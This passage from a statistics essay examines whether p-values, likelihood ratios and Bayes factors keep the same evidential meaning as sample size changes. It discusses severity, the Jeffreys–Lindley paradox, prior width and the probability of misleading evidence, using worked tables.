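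A significant result from a large trial is therefore probably right, while one from a small trial is as likely to be wrong as right. This arithmetic is correct for all results with p at or below 0.05 taken together, but the heading refers to "a given P-value". If a trial reports p = 0.05 exactly, in favour of the new treatment, the normal approximation with the same levels of power gives a likelihood ratio for a real difference of about 5.4 if the trial is small and 1.8 if it is large. With prior odds of 1 to 5, the probability that the treatments really differ is 52% after the small trial and 26% after the large one, which is the reverse of the order in the heading.

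### "Significant" and "p = 0.05"

A report of "significant at the 0.05 level" is data, so it has a likelihood ratio. The probability of this report is 0.05 under H0, whatever the sample size, and equals the power of the test under H1, so the ratio is the power divided by 0.05. In the standard example, the ratio is 3.4 with 4 measurements, 10 with 16 and 20 with 64. It keeps rising with sample size but cannot exceed 20, because power cannot exceed 1.

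These figures are for a report that leaves out the direction of the effect. If the report adds that the effect was positive, its probability halves under H0 but hardly changes under H1, so the ratios become 6.7, 21 and 39. We should compare these with the ratios for a positive effect with p exactly 0.05, which are 4.3, 6.8 and 0.85.

The two sets of figures diverge because "significant" covers many different results. The likelihood ratio for "significant" is the average of the likelihood ratios for all of these results, weighted by their probability under H0. With 64 measurements, the expected z under H1 is about 4, which has a likelihood ratio of about 3,000. Results near this value contribute nearly all of the average, whereas a z of 1.96 is the weakest result that counts as significant.

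Colquhoun (2019), in *A response to critiques of "The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values"*, calls the two calculations "p-less-than" and "p-equals", and notes that p-equals gives the smaller likelihood ratio for any given p-value. Most ways of calculating p-equals give a likelihood ratio of about 3 for p = 0.05, far below the odds of 19 to 1 that people might wrongly infer from that p-value. The gap between the two calculations is large in Goodman's example with 90% power, but he notes that it has little practical importance once p is below 0.001.

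Ferguson (2022), in *Bayesian interpretation of p values in clinical trials*, uses a more realistic prior and also finds that the same p-value can be stronger evidence in a smaller trial. He imagines a trial that needs 683 patients per arm for 80% power but stops at 341 because recruitment is too slow. The investigator gave the drug a 20% chance of having a worthwhile effect and was optimistic about how large that effect would be. A result of p = 0.05 raises that probability to 59% in the shortened trial, but only to 54% in the full one. The corresponding Bayes factors are 5.8 and 4.7. The difference is small, but it contradicts the common view that the shortened trial's p-value deserves less trust.

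When Ferguson replaces "p = 0.05" with "p ≤ 0.05", the probability of a worthwhile effect at first rises with sample size, as it does in Peto and Pike's calculation, but then falls in very large trials. It falls because Ferguson counts tiny real effects as "no worthwhile effect", and a very large trial will often find these significant too. This fall does not happen in the standard example, because H0 there allows only a mean of exactly 0.

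He also repeats the calculation for an investigator who expects any effect to be small. The pattern for an exact p = 0.05 is then quite different, because in the formula for ln LR a small expected effect puts the peak of the curve at a much larger sample size. An ordinary trial may therefore still be on the rising side.

Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016) recommend that researchers report the power divided by the significance threshold, which they call the "pre-experimental rejection ratio", when they present the design of an experiment, and the Bayes factor when they present the results. Mayo (2016), in *Fallacies of Rejection, Nouvelle Cuisine, and assorted New Monsters*, objects to the rejection ratio. She gives the example of a one-sided test that rejects H0 when the observed mean is at least 1.96 standard errors above 0, and that has a power of 0.999 against an alternative 4.96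 standard errors above 0. Dividing this power by the significance threshold of 0.025 gives about 40. But if the observed mean is exactly 1.96 standard errors above 0, it is closer to 0 than to the alternative, and Mayo calls it absurd to say that the data support the alternative 40 times as much as H0.

A likelihoodist would agree with her, since the likelihood ratio for that observation favours H0 by 13 to 1. Her example is a good argument against applying the first ratio to a result already observed. It is less effective against Bayarri and colleagues, who recommend a different number for that purpose.

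The disagreement over whether a larger sample makes a significant result stronger or weaker evidence is largely about what the reader knows. If the reader knows only that the result was significant, a larger sample makes it stronger evidence. If the reader knows the exact p-value and has a specific effect in mind, the same p-value becomes weaker evidence as the sample grows, once the study has more than about 50% power for that effect. Most modern papers report the exact p-value, and a reader who has it should use it rather than rely only on the fact that the result was significant.

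### What the psychologists believed

In 1963, Rosenthal and Gaito asked psychologists how much confidence they had in results with various p-values and sample sizes. Mayo reports that the psychologists had substantially more confidence in results from larger samples, even when the p-values were the same. She quotes a later commentator who asked how a group of psychologists could "be so wrong". In 2018, the voters in D'Agostino McGowan's Twitter poll gave the same answer as the psychologists.

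Mayo calls it the "mountains out of molehills" fallacy to take a just-significant result from a larger sample as evidence of a larger departure from H0. A larger sample makes a test more sensitive, so a result that only just reaches significance points to a smaller departure. She compares an alarm that goes off when someone burns toast with one that goes off only when the house is ablaze. Hearing the less sensitive alarm from far away gives us more reason to fear for the house.

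This shows that the psychologists were wrong if they meant that the larger study was evidence of a larger effect. But the survey was about confidence, and being confident that an effect exists is different from believing that it is larger. Peto and Pike's arithmetic would have supported psychologists who read "p = 0.05" as "significant". It would also have supported those who had a very small effect in mind, since the likelihood ratio for a mean of 0.1 doubles when the sample grows from 16 to 100 measurements.

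They may also have distrusted small studies for other reasons. Ferguson points out that small trials tend to be exploratory, so we might doubt a p-value of 0.05 from one because we already doubted the drug. Peto and Pike add that small trials which find no difference rarely attract attention, so the published ones give a biased picture. Doubts about the drug belong in the prior odds, and doubts about publication are about which results reach the reader. Neither reason supports the view that the same p-value from an honestly reported trial is stronger evidence when the trial is larger.

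### Sensitivity to sample size as a virtue

Defenders of p-values reply that a test should respond to sample size. Greenland (2019), in *Valid P-Values Behave Exactly as They Should*, illustrates this with a study of infants who took ibuprofen or acetaminophen. Kidney problems were 1.84 times as frequent with ibuprofen, but the estimate was so imprecise that the p-value was 0.25. If a study four times as large had produced the same estimate, the p-value would have been 0.02. Greenland says this is how a measure of evidence should behave, because the same distance from H0 means more when the estimate is more precise. Huisman (2022), in *Are P-values and Bayes factors valid measures of evidential strength?*, similarly argues that any measure of evidence should be ordered by both sample size and effect size.

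Greenland is right about this, but he holds the estimate fixed and lets the p-value change. Likelihood ratios also change with sample size when the estimate is fixed. In the standard example, a sample mean of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.6 with 4 measurements and 7.4 with 16. The criticism of p-values concerns the opposite case, in which the p-value stays fixed and the estimate changes.

For that case, Greenland gives the third answer, that equal p-values are equally strong evidence. He means evidence against the tested hypothesis alone, which he measures as the negative base-2 logarithm of the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 then provides 4.3 bits of information against H0, slightly more than four heads in four tosses provide against the fairness of a coin. The figure is the same for 20 patients and for 2,000 because Greenland calculates it from the p-value alone. The two sides disagree about whether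 this is a good measure of evidence, so its constancy across sample sizes cannot settle the matter.

His practical advice brings him closer to the critics. He recommends that researchers also calculate p-values for other hypotheses that matter, such as the smallest important effect. In the standard example, we can calculate the p-value for a mean of 0.5 while keeping the p-value for a mean of 0 at 0.05.

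| Measurements | Bits against a mean of 0 | Bits against a mean of 0.5 | LR, mean 0.5 over mean 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.3 | 0.05 | 6.8 |
| 64 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 0.07 |

The two columns of bits together lead to much the same judgment as the likelihood ratio. Unlike the ratio, they also show that neither hypothesis fits particularly well with 64 measurements. But only the second column changes with sample size, and a reader who has only the usual p-value doesn't see that column.

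Another common criticism is that very large studies produce small p-values for trivial effects. Greenland blames this on the habit of testing whether an effect is exactly zero, and suggests testing whether it lies within a range that is practically equivalent to zero. Suppose any mean between −0.1 and 0.1 is negligible, and take the largest p-value for any mean in that range. The trial with 20 patients then has p = 0.07 and the trial with 2,000 has p = 0.99, although both had p = 0.05 for a mean of exactly 0. This is good advice, and it also confirms that readers could not tell from the original p-value whether the effect was large enough to matter.

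### Severity

Mayo and Spanos deal with sample size by assigning a number, called severity, to each claim drawn from a test. Suppose a test has rejected H0 with a positive result, and someone claims that the true mean is greater than, say, 0.25. The severity of this claim is the probability of getting a smaller sample mean than the one observed if the true mean were exactly 0.25. High severity means that the sample mean would probably have been smaller if the claim were false. Mayo and Spanos usually work with one-sided tests, for which z = 1.96 gives a p-value of 0.025.

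| Claim | 4 measurements | 16 measurements | 100 measurements | 400 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean is greater than 0 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Mean is greater than 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Mean is greater than 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| Mean is greater than 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The four studies, all with z = 1.96, illustrate Mayo's point about molehills numerically. The claim that the mean is greater than 0.5 has fairly good grounds with 4 measurements but practically none with 100, where even the claim that it is greater than 0.25 is poorly supported.

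A barely significant result in a large study is poor support for a large effect, whether measured by severity or by the likelihood ratio. The two measures differ more for small studies. As the sample grows from 4 to 16 measurements, the likelihood ratio for a mean of 0.5 rises from 4.3 to 6.8, while the severity of "greater than 0.5" falls from 0.83 to 0.48. This happens because the likelihood ratio evaluates the claim that the true mean equals 0.5, while severity evaluates the claim that it is greater than 0.5. With 4 measurements, the sample mean is 0.98, far enough above 0.5 to support "greater than 0.5" well but "equal to 0.5" not especially well. With 16 measurements, the sample mean is 0.49, almost exactly the value under H1.

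Severity is a coherent answer to the problem of large samples, but accepting it means giving up the idea that "p = 0.05" generally has a fixed evidential meaning by itself. In *How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence*, Spanos classes p-values as "statistical results", distinct from evidence for or against a claim. Turning them into evidence requires a severity calculation, which uses the sample size. The claim in the first row of the table is an exception. Its severity is 0.975 at every sample size because, for that claim, severity equals one minus the one-sided p-value.

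Kager and Meester find the same exception using likelihood ratios. They compare two composite hypotheses about a coin. One spreads the chance of heads evenly over a range just above the value in H0, and the other does the same over an equally wide range just below it. Once there are enough tosses, the likelihood ratio between them depends on the one-sided p-value and not on the number of tosses. A one-sided p-value of 0.025 gives a ratio of 39 in favour of the direction the data support. So if we already know that an effect exists and ask only whether it is positive or negative, a p-value can mean the same in a small study and a large one. However, as Kager and Meester note, this comparison does not include H0 itself.

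## Bayes factors with a fixed prior and the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Researchers usually ask whether the mean is 0, and rarely want to compare 0 with an exact alternative such as 0.5. Their H1 is therefore the composite hypothesis "the mean is not 0". The proof that a likelihood ratio means the same at every sample size covers only simple hypotheses, but averaging the likelihood over a prior turns H1 into a simple one. Suppose we choose a standard normal prior for the mean under H1 before the study, and use it at every sample size. This prior is densest near 0 and puts about 5% of its weight on means below −2 or above 2.

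Averaging over the prior in this way lets H1 assign a definite probability density to every possible data set. We could simulate data from H1 by drawing a mean from the prior and then drawing n measurements with that mean. The distribution of such data is the predictive distribution of H1. The predictive distribution of H0 is that of n independent measurements with mean 0. The Bayes factor is the density of the observed data under H1's predictive distribution divided by their density under H0's, so it is an ordinary likelihood ratio. Chugg and colleagues allow any probability density in the numerator of a likelihood ratio, including a predictive density.

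The earlier proof then applies without change, so the strong reading holds as long as H1 keeps the same prior.

Bayes factors from separate studies can't simply be multiplied, as likelihood ratios for two fixed means can. Two studies of 10 measurements, each with z = 1.96, each have a Bayes factor of 1.7. Multiplying the unrounded values gives 3.0, but the Bayes factor for all 20 measurements is 8.5. The studies are not independent under H1, because the first provides information about where the mean lies. If we update the prior with the first study before analysing the second, the second has a Bayes factor of 4.9, and multiplying the unrounded values gives the correct 8.5.

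### From z to the Bayes factor

The sample mean contains everything the measurements can tell us about the true mean, so we can work with z alone. If H0 is true, z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If H1 is true, the sample mean is the sum of a true mean with variance 1 and a sampling error with variance 1/n. Its variance is 1 + 1/n, which gives z a variance of n + 1. The density of z is then proportional to exp(−z²/2) under H0 and to exp(−z²/(2(n + 1)))/√(n + 1) under H1. Dividing the second by the first gives

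Bayes factor = exp(nz²/(2(n + 1))) ÷ √(n + 1).

We can now hold the p-value at 0.05 again and let the study grow.

| Measurements | Sample mean that gives p = 0.05 | Bayes factor, H1 over H0 | Probability of H0, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.22 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 0.07 | 94% |

A result with p = 0.05 is slight evidence against H0 with 10 measurements and strong evidence for it with 10,000. The evidence starts to favour H0 at about 42 measurements. Using an approximation from the 1930s, Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026) also find in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* that p = 0.05 from 100 observations favours H0 by 1.5 to 1.

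Nearly all of the decline comes from the square root. The exponential part only rises from 5.7 to 6.8, the same upper limit as before, so in large studies the Bayes factor at p = 0.05 is about 6.8/√n. It falls much more slowly than the likelihood ratio for the single alternative of 0.5, which had already reached 0.07 at 100 measurements, because the prior also gives some weight to means small enough to explain the data. The range of such means narrows as the sample grows.

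### Jeffreys, Lindley and Bartlett

A p-value can thus lead a researcher to reject H0 while a Bayes factor from the same data favours it. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, trace it through 16 articles and two books that Jeffreys published between 1935 and 1957. In a 1934 letter to Fisher, Jeffreys had complained that seismologists kept a term in an equation if it exceeded "some arbitrary multiple of its standard error". He wanted a rule he could justify, and the one he found contained a factor of √n, so the multiple grows with the sample size. In his 1936 table, the Bayes factor is 1 when an estimate is 1.36 standard errors from zero with 10 observations, 2.04 with 100 and 3.33 with 100,000.

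Jeffreys explained this by comparing two coincidences. With 10,000 measurements in the standard example, the sample mean falls within 0.02 of zero 95% of the time if H0 is true. If H1 is true, it falls that close to zero only 1.6% of the time, because the true mean could be almost anywhere between −2 and 2. A sample mean of 0.0196 is therefore a little surprising under H0 and much more surprising under H1. Jeffreys advised adopting the hypothesis that requires the less remarkable coincidence, which here is H0.

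Fisher took the opposite view. He wrote in 1934 that an accurate p-value already makes full allowance for sample size, and that we "should be influenced in our judgment only by the value of probability indicated". But Jeffreys thought he and Fisher would seldom disagree in practice. By 1937 he had met only one case in which their rules led to different decisions. The node of Venus, the point where the planet's orbit crosses a reference plane, seemed to move faster than Einstein's theory of gravitation allowed, by 3.5 standard errors (a p-value of about 0.0004). From 12,319 observations, Jeffreys calculated a Bayes factor of about 6 in favour of no excess motion.

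Lindley made the disagreement famous, and Shafer (1982) credits him with being the first to call it a paradox. In *A Statistical Paradox* (1957), Lindley began with an idea very like sample size invariance. He argued that a prior probability of one half is the same degree of conviction today and tomorrow, just as a yard of cloth is the same length. Significance levels need this property too if they are used to measure conviction, but they lack it, because 5% in a small sample "does not mean the same as 5 % in to-morrow's large one".

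Lindley spread the prior under H1 evenly over an interval. If H0 starts with a probability of 50%, a result with p = 0.05 lowers that probability to 37% with 100 measurements, leaves it unchanged with about 300 and raises it to 85% with 10,000. He applied the calculation to telepathy experiments in which a subject guessed one of five symbols. A result significant at 5% after 48 guesses should leave a starting probability of 50% unchanged. According to his table, a result at the same significance level after 16,000 guesses would raise the probability of no telepathy to about 95%.

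Maurice Bartlett soon pointed out that Lindley had left the length of the interval out of his formula. Lindley's numerical examples are still correct for an interval of length 1. But with the length included, an infinitely long interval makes the Bayes factor favour H0 infinitely strongly whatever the data, which Bartlett called a "silly answer". Wagenmakers and Ly note that Jeffreys had seen this problem in 1935.

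### Rouder's simulation

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder used a simulation in 2014 to check whether Bayes factors can be interpreted as intended. De Heide and Grünwald (2018) repeated it in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, using the Bayes factor derived above and even prior odds. They simulated 20,000 runs under H0, each with 10 measurements from a distribution with mean 0. They simulated another 20,000 under H1, drawing a mean from the standard normal prior for each run and then 10 measurements from a distribution with that mean. They calculated the posterior odds for each run and grouped runs with similar odds. If the calculated odds are right, the group with odds near 3.5 to 1 for H1 should contain about 3.5 times as many runs from H1 as from H0. The observed ratios matched the calculated odds to within simulation error.

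Rouder also ran a version in which the sample size varied. Each of the 40,000 runs continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or until there were 25 measurements. The agreement was just as good. This is a more direct test of invariance, because runs that ended with a Bayes factor slightly above 10 could have had any number of measurements from 1 to 25. All the runs that stopped early favoured H1, because the Bayes factor for H0 cannot exceed √(n + 1), which is 5.1 at 25 measurements. Odds of 10 to 1 for H0 require at least 99 measurements.

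Lindley had anticipated this result. An experimenter who keeps sampling until p = 0.05 will eventually get there even if H0 is true. But if H0 is true, this tends to take a large sample, at which p = 0.05 gives a Bayes factor that favours H0.

The agreement in both versions follows from the proof, so the simulation is more useful for showing what the proof assumes. Rouder drew the means for H1 from the prior he used to calculate the Bayes factor. If every real effect were instead exactly 0.5 and an analyst still used the standard normal prior, a reported Bayes factor of 3 should be 5.0 with 10 measurements and 0.93 with 100. The same number has different meanings at different sample sizes because the prior does not describe the effects that actually occur.

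De Heide and Grünwald consider Rouder's check of limited relevance because most researchers who use Bayes factors take a conventional prior that they don't really believe. The invariance still holds exactly for the hypothesis with that prior, but a researcher who cares about a particular effect, or about effects with a different distribution, cannot assume that the reported number applies to those effects.

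### The width of the prior

Another common objection is that the paradox comes from using a standard normal prior. If the prior has standard deviation τ instead of 1, we replace n with nτ² in the formula. For a given z, making the prior ten times as wide therefore has the same effect as taking a hundred times as many measurements. The next table gives the Bayes factor at p = 0.05 for three widths.

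| Measurements | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.007 |

With 100 measurements, the narrowest prior gives evidence for H1 and the other two give evidence for H0. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, proves that such a reversal is possible for any result that is significant at 0.05, and stresses that it happens at realistic sample sizes. In the standard example, it is possible whenever z is greater than 1 or less than −1, which includes unremarkable data. However, someone choosing a prior to manipulate the result has more room to favour H0 than H1. When p = 0.05, no normal prior centred on 0 can give a Bayes factor of more than 2.1 to 1 in favour of H1, but a wide enough prior can give an arbitrarily large one in favour of H0.

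Jeffreys's Venus example also depended on the width of the prior. In the standard example, z = 3.5 with 12,319 measurements gives a Bayes factor of about 4 in favour of H1. A factor of 6 in favour of H0 would require a prior about 25 times as wide. Jeffreys wrote that the critical multiple depends on the range of possible differences as well as on the number of observations.

The objection shows that a Bayes factor is incomplete without its prior, just as a likelihood ratio is incomplete without its alternative, but it does not show that a Bayes factor's meaning changes with sample size. Along each row of the table, H1 changes and the data stay the same, while down each column the data change and both H1 and the p-value of 0.05 stay the same. The claim that the meaning is invariant applies when H1 and the value of the Bayes factor are both fixed. The value 0.67 appears twice in the table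 and multiplies the odds by 0.67 both times, even though H1 differs between the two cases.

Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, notes that the two ways of reading the formula are mathematically equivalent, but he cares more about the one in which the prior widens. He finds nothing paradoxical in it, because if the mean under H1 could be anything at all, H1 predicts nothing in particular and we should prefer a definite value. Lovric (2025) objects to a 1993 article in which Robert defined the paradox by letting the prior variance go to infinity. Lovric is right to separate the two readings, because Lindley's complaint about the 5% level concerns a prior that stays fixed while the sample grows.

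More data do not remove the influence of the prior's width on the Bayes factor. In a large sample, doubling the width roughly halves the Bayes factor for H1. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, observes that this surprises people who know Bayesian methods from estimation, where the prior usually matters less as data accumulate.

Cousins also shows that the Bayes factor depends on precision rather than directly on the number of observations, which is not well defined in some experiments. For a given z, the Bayes factor in favour of H0 is proportional to the width of the prior divided by the standard error. Halving the standard error with a better detector therefore doubles the Bayes factor at the same z, just as collecting four times as much data does.

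Wagenmakers and Ly argue that we can't avoid the paradox by blaming the prior for being too wide. That complaint could be made after any small estimate, so if we accepted it, no data could ever support H0. They add that any fixed width eventually leads to the paradox as the sample grows. In the table, even with τ = 0.1, a result with p = 0.05 favours H0 once there are more than about 4,200 measurements.

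Bartlett suggested letting the prior narrow in proportion to 1/√n, because researchers plan large studies when they expect small effects. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) similarly constructs priors that are indifferent to sample size, which removes the paradox. With τ = 1/√n, p = 0.05 has a Bayes factor of 1.8 in every study, but this constant value comes from comparing H0 with a different H1 at each sample size. This Bayes factor cannot favour H0 by more than 1.4 to 1, even when the sample mean is exactly 0 in a study of a million people. Wagenmakers and Ly regard that limit as the main flaw in Bartlett's proposal.

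### Can the mean be exactly 0?

Other critics say it makes no sense to give H0, a single value, its own prior probability, because no drug has an effect of exactly zero. Berger and Sellke (1987) acknowledged that the paradox depends on large samples and, to some extent, on the plausibility of an exact null. Lindley thought that some exact nulls were plausible, such as no linkage between two genes, since most pairs of genes are on different chromosomes and so have no linkage at all. Cousins gives examples from physics, such as the hypothesis that the photon has no mass, and remarks that statisticians who dismiss exact nulls have evidently not spent time with particle physicists.

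For drug trials the critics are probably right, but an exact null can still be a good approximation. Cousins's condition is that the range of values H0 stands for must be much narrower than the standard error, and the standard error must be much narrower than the prior under H1. Suppose "no effect" means any mean between −0.01 and 0.01. With 100 measurements the standard error is 0.1, so treating H0 as exactly 0 does little harm. With 10,000 measurements the standard error is 0.01, so the approximation is no longer safe. Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes the whole paradox to using an exact null in place of a small range of acceptable values.

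Wagenmakers and Ly dispute that diagnosis. They replace the exact null with a narrow normal prior centred on 0 and show that, at a fixed p-value, the Bayes factor still eventually favours H0 as the sample grows. But its support for H0 now has a limit, equal to the prior standard deviation under H1 divided by the one under H0. If these are 1 and 0.1, the limit is 10 to 1. At p = 0.05, the Bayes factor then favours H0 by 2.8 to 1 with 100 measurements and by 9.8 to 1 with 10,000.

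This answers the claim that the paradox needs an exact null, but it also makes the conflict less serious. The p-value is still for the hypothesis that the mean is exactly 0, which nobody in this version of the problem believes. There can be strong evidence both that a mean is not exactly 0 and that it is close to 0.

The statistician José Bernardo, quoted by Cousins and by Wagenmakers and Ly, raised the more practical worry that the Bayes factor will often favour a false H0 if the true mean is only a few standard errors from 0. With 10,000 measurements and a true mean of 0.02, this happens about 85% of the time. Such means are rare under the prior, so these errors are consistent with the calibration that Rouder found, but they are still a problem for a researcher to whom an effect of 0.02 matters.

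### Does the paradox discredit either side?

Robert questions whether it makes sense to hold z at 1.96 while n grows. As a single study expands, z keeps fluctuating around 0 if H0 is true. If H0 is false, z moves towards infinity, and both the p-value and the Bayes factor eventually count against H0. Huge studies of real effects should therefore produce few p-values of 0.05. But a reader may still compare two published results that both have p = 0.05. If one comes from a huge study, its p-value favours H0 because real effects rarely produce such a value in a study that large.

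Aris Spanos defended the frequentist side in a 2013 article, which Robert answered in his paper. Spanos argued that a small p-value in a large sample is not paradoxical, because a sensitive test will detect tiny departures from H0, and a severity assessment can then show how large a departure the data warrant. He also objected that a Bayes factor can favour H0 even though the data support other values better. He is right about this in the standard example, because the value of the mean that best fits the data is always the sample mean.

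Robert replies that nobody had any interest in that value before seeing the data. Choosing it afterwards is like naming the trick deck after the card has been turned over, and averaging over a prior accounts for that choice. He also argues that severity requires the user to decide how severe a test must be and how large a departure matters. That is fair, but a Bayesian has to choose a prior, so both methods require the researcher to judge which effects are plausible or important.

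*Testing a Precise Null Hypothesis* (Sprenger, 2013) concludes that neither school resolves the paradox and recommends a criterion proposed by Bernardo, which measures how much worse we should expect H0 to predict new data than the parameter values that the existing data make plausible. Using this criterion does not commit us to H0 being true. However, if the new sample is as large as the old one and the prior is flat, the criterion in the standard example equals (z² + 1)/2. A result with p = 0.05 then scores 2.4 at every sample size, so the criterion removes the conflict by depending only on the p-value.

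Frequentists can also move towards the Bayesian answer by using a stricter threshold when the sample is very large. Neyman and Pearson's theory doesn't require a threshold of 0.05 in every study, and Egon Pearson called such an adjustment "quite legitimate" in 1953. Wagenmakers and Ly point out that someone who minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates, instead of fixing one of them, will also demand a larger z as the sample grows. With the standard normal prior, the Bayes factor is 1 at p = 0.10 with 10 measurements, at p = 0.03 with 100 and at p = 0.002 with 10,000. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) likewise attributes the paradox to a threshold that rises slowly with n, rather than to a deficiency in either framework. Adjusting the threshold for sample size reconciles the two schools' decisions, but it means that a given p-value no longer calls for the same response at every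 sample size.

Wagenmakers and Ly also construct the paradox without p-values. They imagine three studies, with 20, 82 and 332 observations. In each, a Bayesian who assumes that there is an effect finds it 48 times as likely to be positive as negative. When the same Bayesian compares "some effect" with "no effect", using one fixed prior, the Bayes factors for an effect are 2, 1 and 1/2. In the largest study, the data are therefore strong evidence that any effect is positive and weak evidence that there is no effect. These conclusions are consistent because the first assumes that there is an effect and the second doesn't. Each Bayes factor has the same meaning at all three sample sizes.

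## What sample size does change: the probability of misleading evidence

A likelihood ratio of 8 multiplies the odds by 8 at every sample size, but a study's chance of producing a ratio that large depends heavily on the number of measurements. Sometimes the ratio strongly favours H1 even though H0 is true. Royall called such strong evidence for a false hypothesis "misleading evidence". The ratio is still correct in such a case, but the sample is unrepresentative by chance.

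In *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints*, Blume and Choi (2017) separate three quantities: the strength of the evidence, the probability that a study design will produce misleading evidence, and the probability that evidence already observed is misleading. If the prior odds are even and the likelihood ratio is 8 in favour of H1, the probability that the observed evidence is misleading is the probability that H0 is true, which is 1 in 9. This is the same for 16 measurements and for 400. Only the probability that the design will produce misleading evidence changes with sample size.

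### A limit of 1/k

Let k be the ratio that we count as strong evidence, such as 8. Take all the data sets of size n whose likelihood ratio is at least k. Each is at least k times as probable under H1 as under H0, so their total probability under H1 is at least k times their total under H0. The total under H1 cannot exceed 1, so the total under H0 cannot exceed 1/k:

P(LR ≥ k, if H0 is true) ≤ 1/k.

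This argument works for any n. If a drug does nothing, a trial has at most a 12.5% chance of producing a ratio of 8 or more in favour of a given effect, and at most a 3.1% chance of producing 32 or more.

The limit also holds for a researcher who recalculates the ratio after every measurement and stops as soon as it reaches k. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if H0 is true, the probability that the ratio ever reaches k is at most 1/k, even if sampling never ends. To see why, we can group the runs that reach k by the measurement at which they first do so. Each group is at least k times as probable under H1 as under H0. The groups' total probability under H1 is at most 1, so their total under H0 is at most 1/k.

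Chugg and colleagues describe the same result as a betting game. A bettor starts with one dollar and reinvests everything in each round, at odds that are fair if H0 is true. The bettor's capital is the likelihood ratio. If H0 is true, the chance of ever reaching eight dollars is at most 1 in 8, however the bettor decides when to quit.

An ordinary p-value has no such protection. A researcher might test after every measurement and stop at the first p-value of 0.05 or less. If H0 is true, Mayo's *Tour II Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) puts the chance of stopping at 19% by the 10th measurement, 37.5% by the 100th and 53% by the 1,000th, and the researcher is certain to stop eventually. In the standard example, the likelihood ratio has about a 9% chance of ever reaching 8, according to an approximation from Blume and Choi.

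### Royall's curve

With a fixed sample size, misleading evidence is usually much rarer than the 1/k limit allows. In the standard example, ln LR = Dz − D²/2, where D = 0.5√n is the gap between the hypotheses in standard errors. The ratio is therefore at least k when z is at least D/2 + ln k/D. If H0 is true, z has a standard normal distribution, so

P(LR ≥ k, if H0 is true) = Φ(−D/2 − ln k/D),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This formula is due to Royall. The table uses it, and the matching formula for ratios of 1/8 or less, to show what happens when H0 is true.

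| Measurements | Misleading: LR ≥ 8 | Weak: LR between 1/8 and 8 | Correct: LR ≤ 1/8 | p ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5% | 93.8% | 5.7% | 1% |
| 16 | 2.1% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 98.1% | 1% |

Misleading evidence becomes more common as the sample grows from 4 to 16 measurements, and then almost disappears. Dennis and colleagues explain that the likelihood ratio in a very small study rarely varies enough to be strongly misleading, so nearly all results are weak. Adding measurements at first turns some weak results into misleading ones. But the probability of a weak or misleading result falls steadily, from 94% to 52% to 2% in the table.

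The curve peaks when D = √(2 ln k), at a height of Φ(−√(2 ln k)). For k = 8 the peak is 2.1%, at about 17 measurements, and for k = 32 it is 0.4%, at about 28. If H1 were a mean of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the peaks would be just as high but would come at much larger samples. Outside the normal case, the formula is a large-sample approximation. *A composite likelihood ratio approach to the analysis of correlated binary data* (2016), a paper on genetic association studies, describes using the formula to choose k when planning a study.

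The height of the peak can also be explained with p-values. A ratio of at least 8 in favour of H1 requires z to be at least 2.04 at every sample size, so it never occurs with a two-sided p-value above 0.041. At the peak, every positive result with p ≤ 0.041 gives a ratio of at least 8. When H0 is true, such results occur half of 4.1% of the time, or about 2%. At other sample sizes, a ratio of 8 requires a larger z, so misleading evidence of this strength is less common.

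An observed ratio of 8 is no stronger as evidence when it comes from a large study, even though misleading ratios are rare in large studies. This is because a ratio close to 8 becomes rare under both hypotheses as the sample grows, as in the earlier coin example.

Sample size does matter to a reader who knows only that the ratio was "at least 8". This report is 12 times as probable under H1 as under H0 with 4 measurements, 23 times with 16 and about 550 times with 100. As with "significant" and "p = 0.05", a larger sample strengthens the vaguer report, but it doesn't change the strength of the evidence from an exact ratio.

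### Should larger samples mislead less often?

The last column of the table never changes because the p-value has the same distribution under H0 at every sample size. *Probability that P-value Provides Misleading Evidence Cannot be Controlled by Sample Size* (Grendár and Judge, 2017) presents this as a problem for someone planning a study. Suppose a researcher counts p ≤ 0.01 as very strong evidence and wants to limit the chance of getting such a p-value when H0 is true. That chance is 1% at every sample size, so a single observation is enough to meet a limit of 1% or more, and no sample is large enough to meet a lower one.

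The problem is less serious than it sounds, because the researcher could demand a smaller p-value. The 1% error rate is also lower than the 2.1% maximum for a likelihood ratio of 8. The criticism is that, with a fixed p-value threshold, the error rate doesn't fall as data accumulate.

Grendár (2011), in *Is the p-value a good measure of evidence?*, considers a series of drug trials in which some of the drugs do nothing. He argues that, as the trials grow, the proportion of useless drugs among those with strong evidence of an effect should fall to zero. If w is the share of useless drugs and the trials are large enough to detect every real effect, the proportion for p ≤ 0.01 is

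0.01w ÷ (0.01w + 1 − w).

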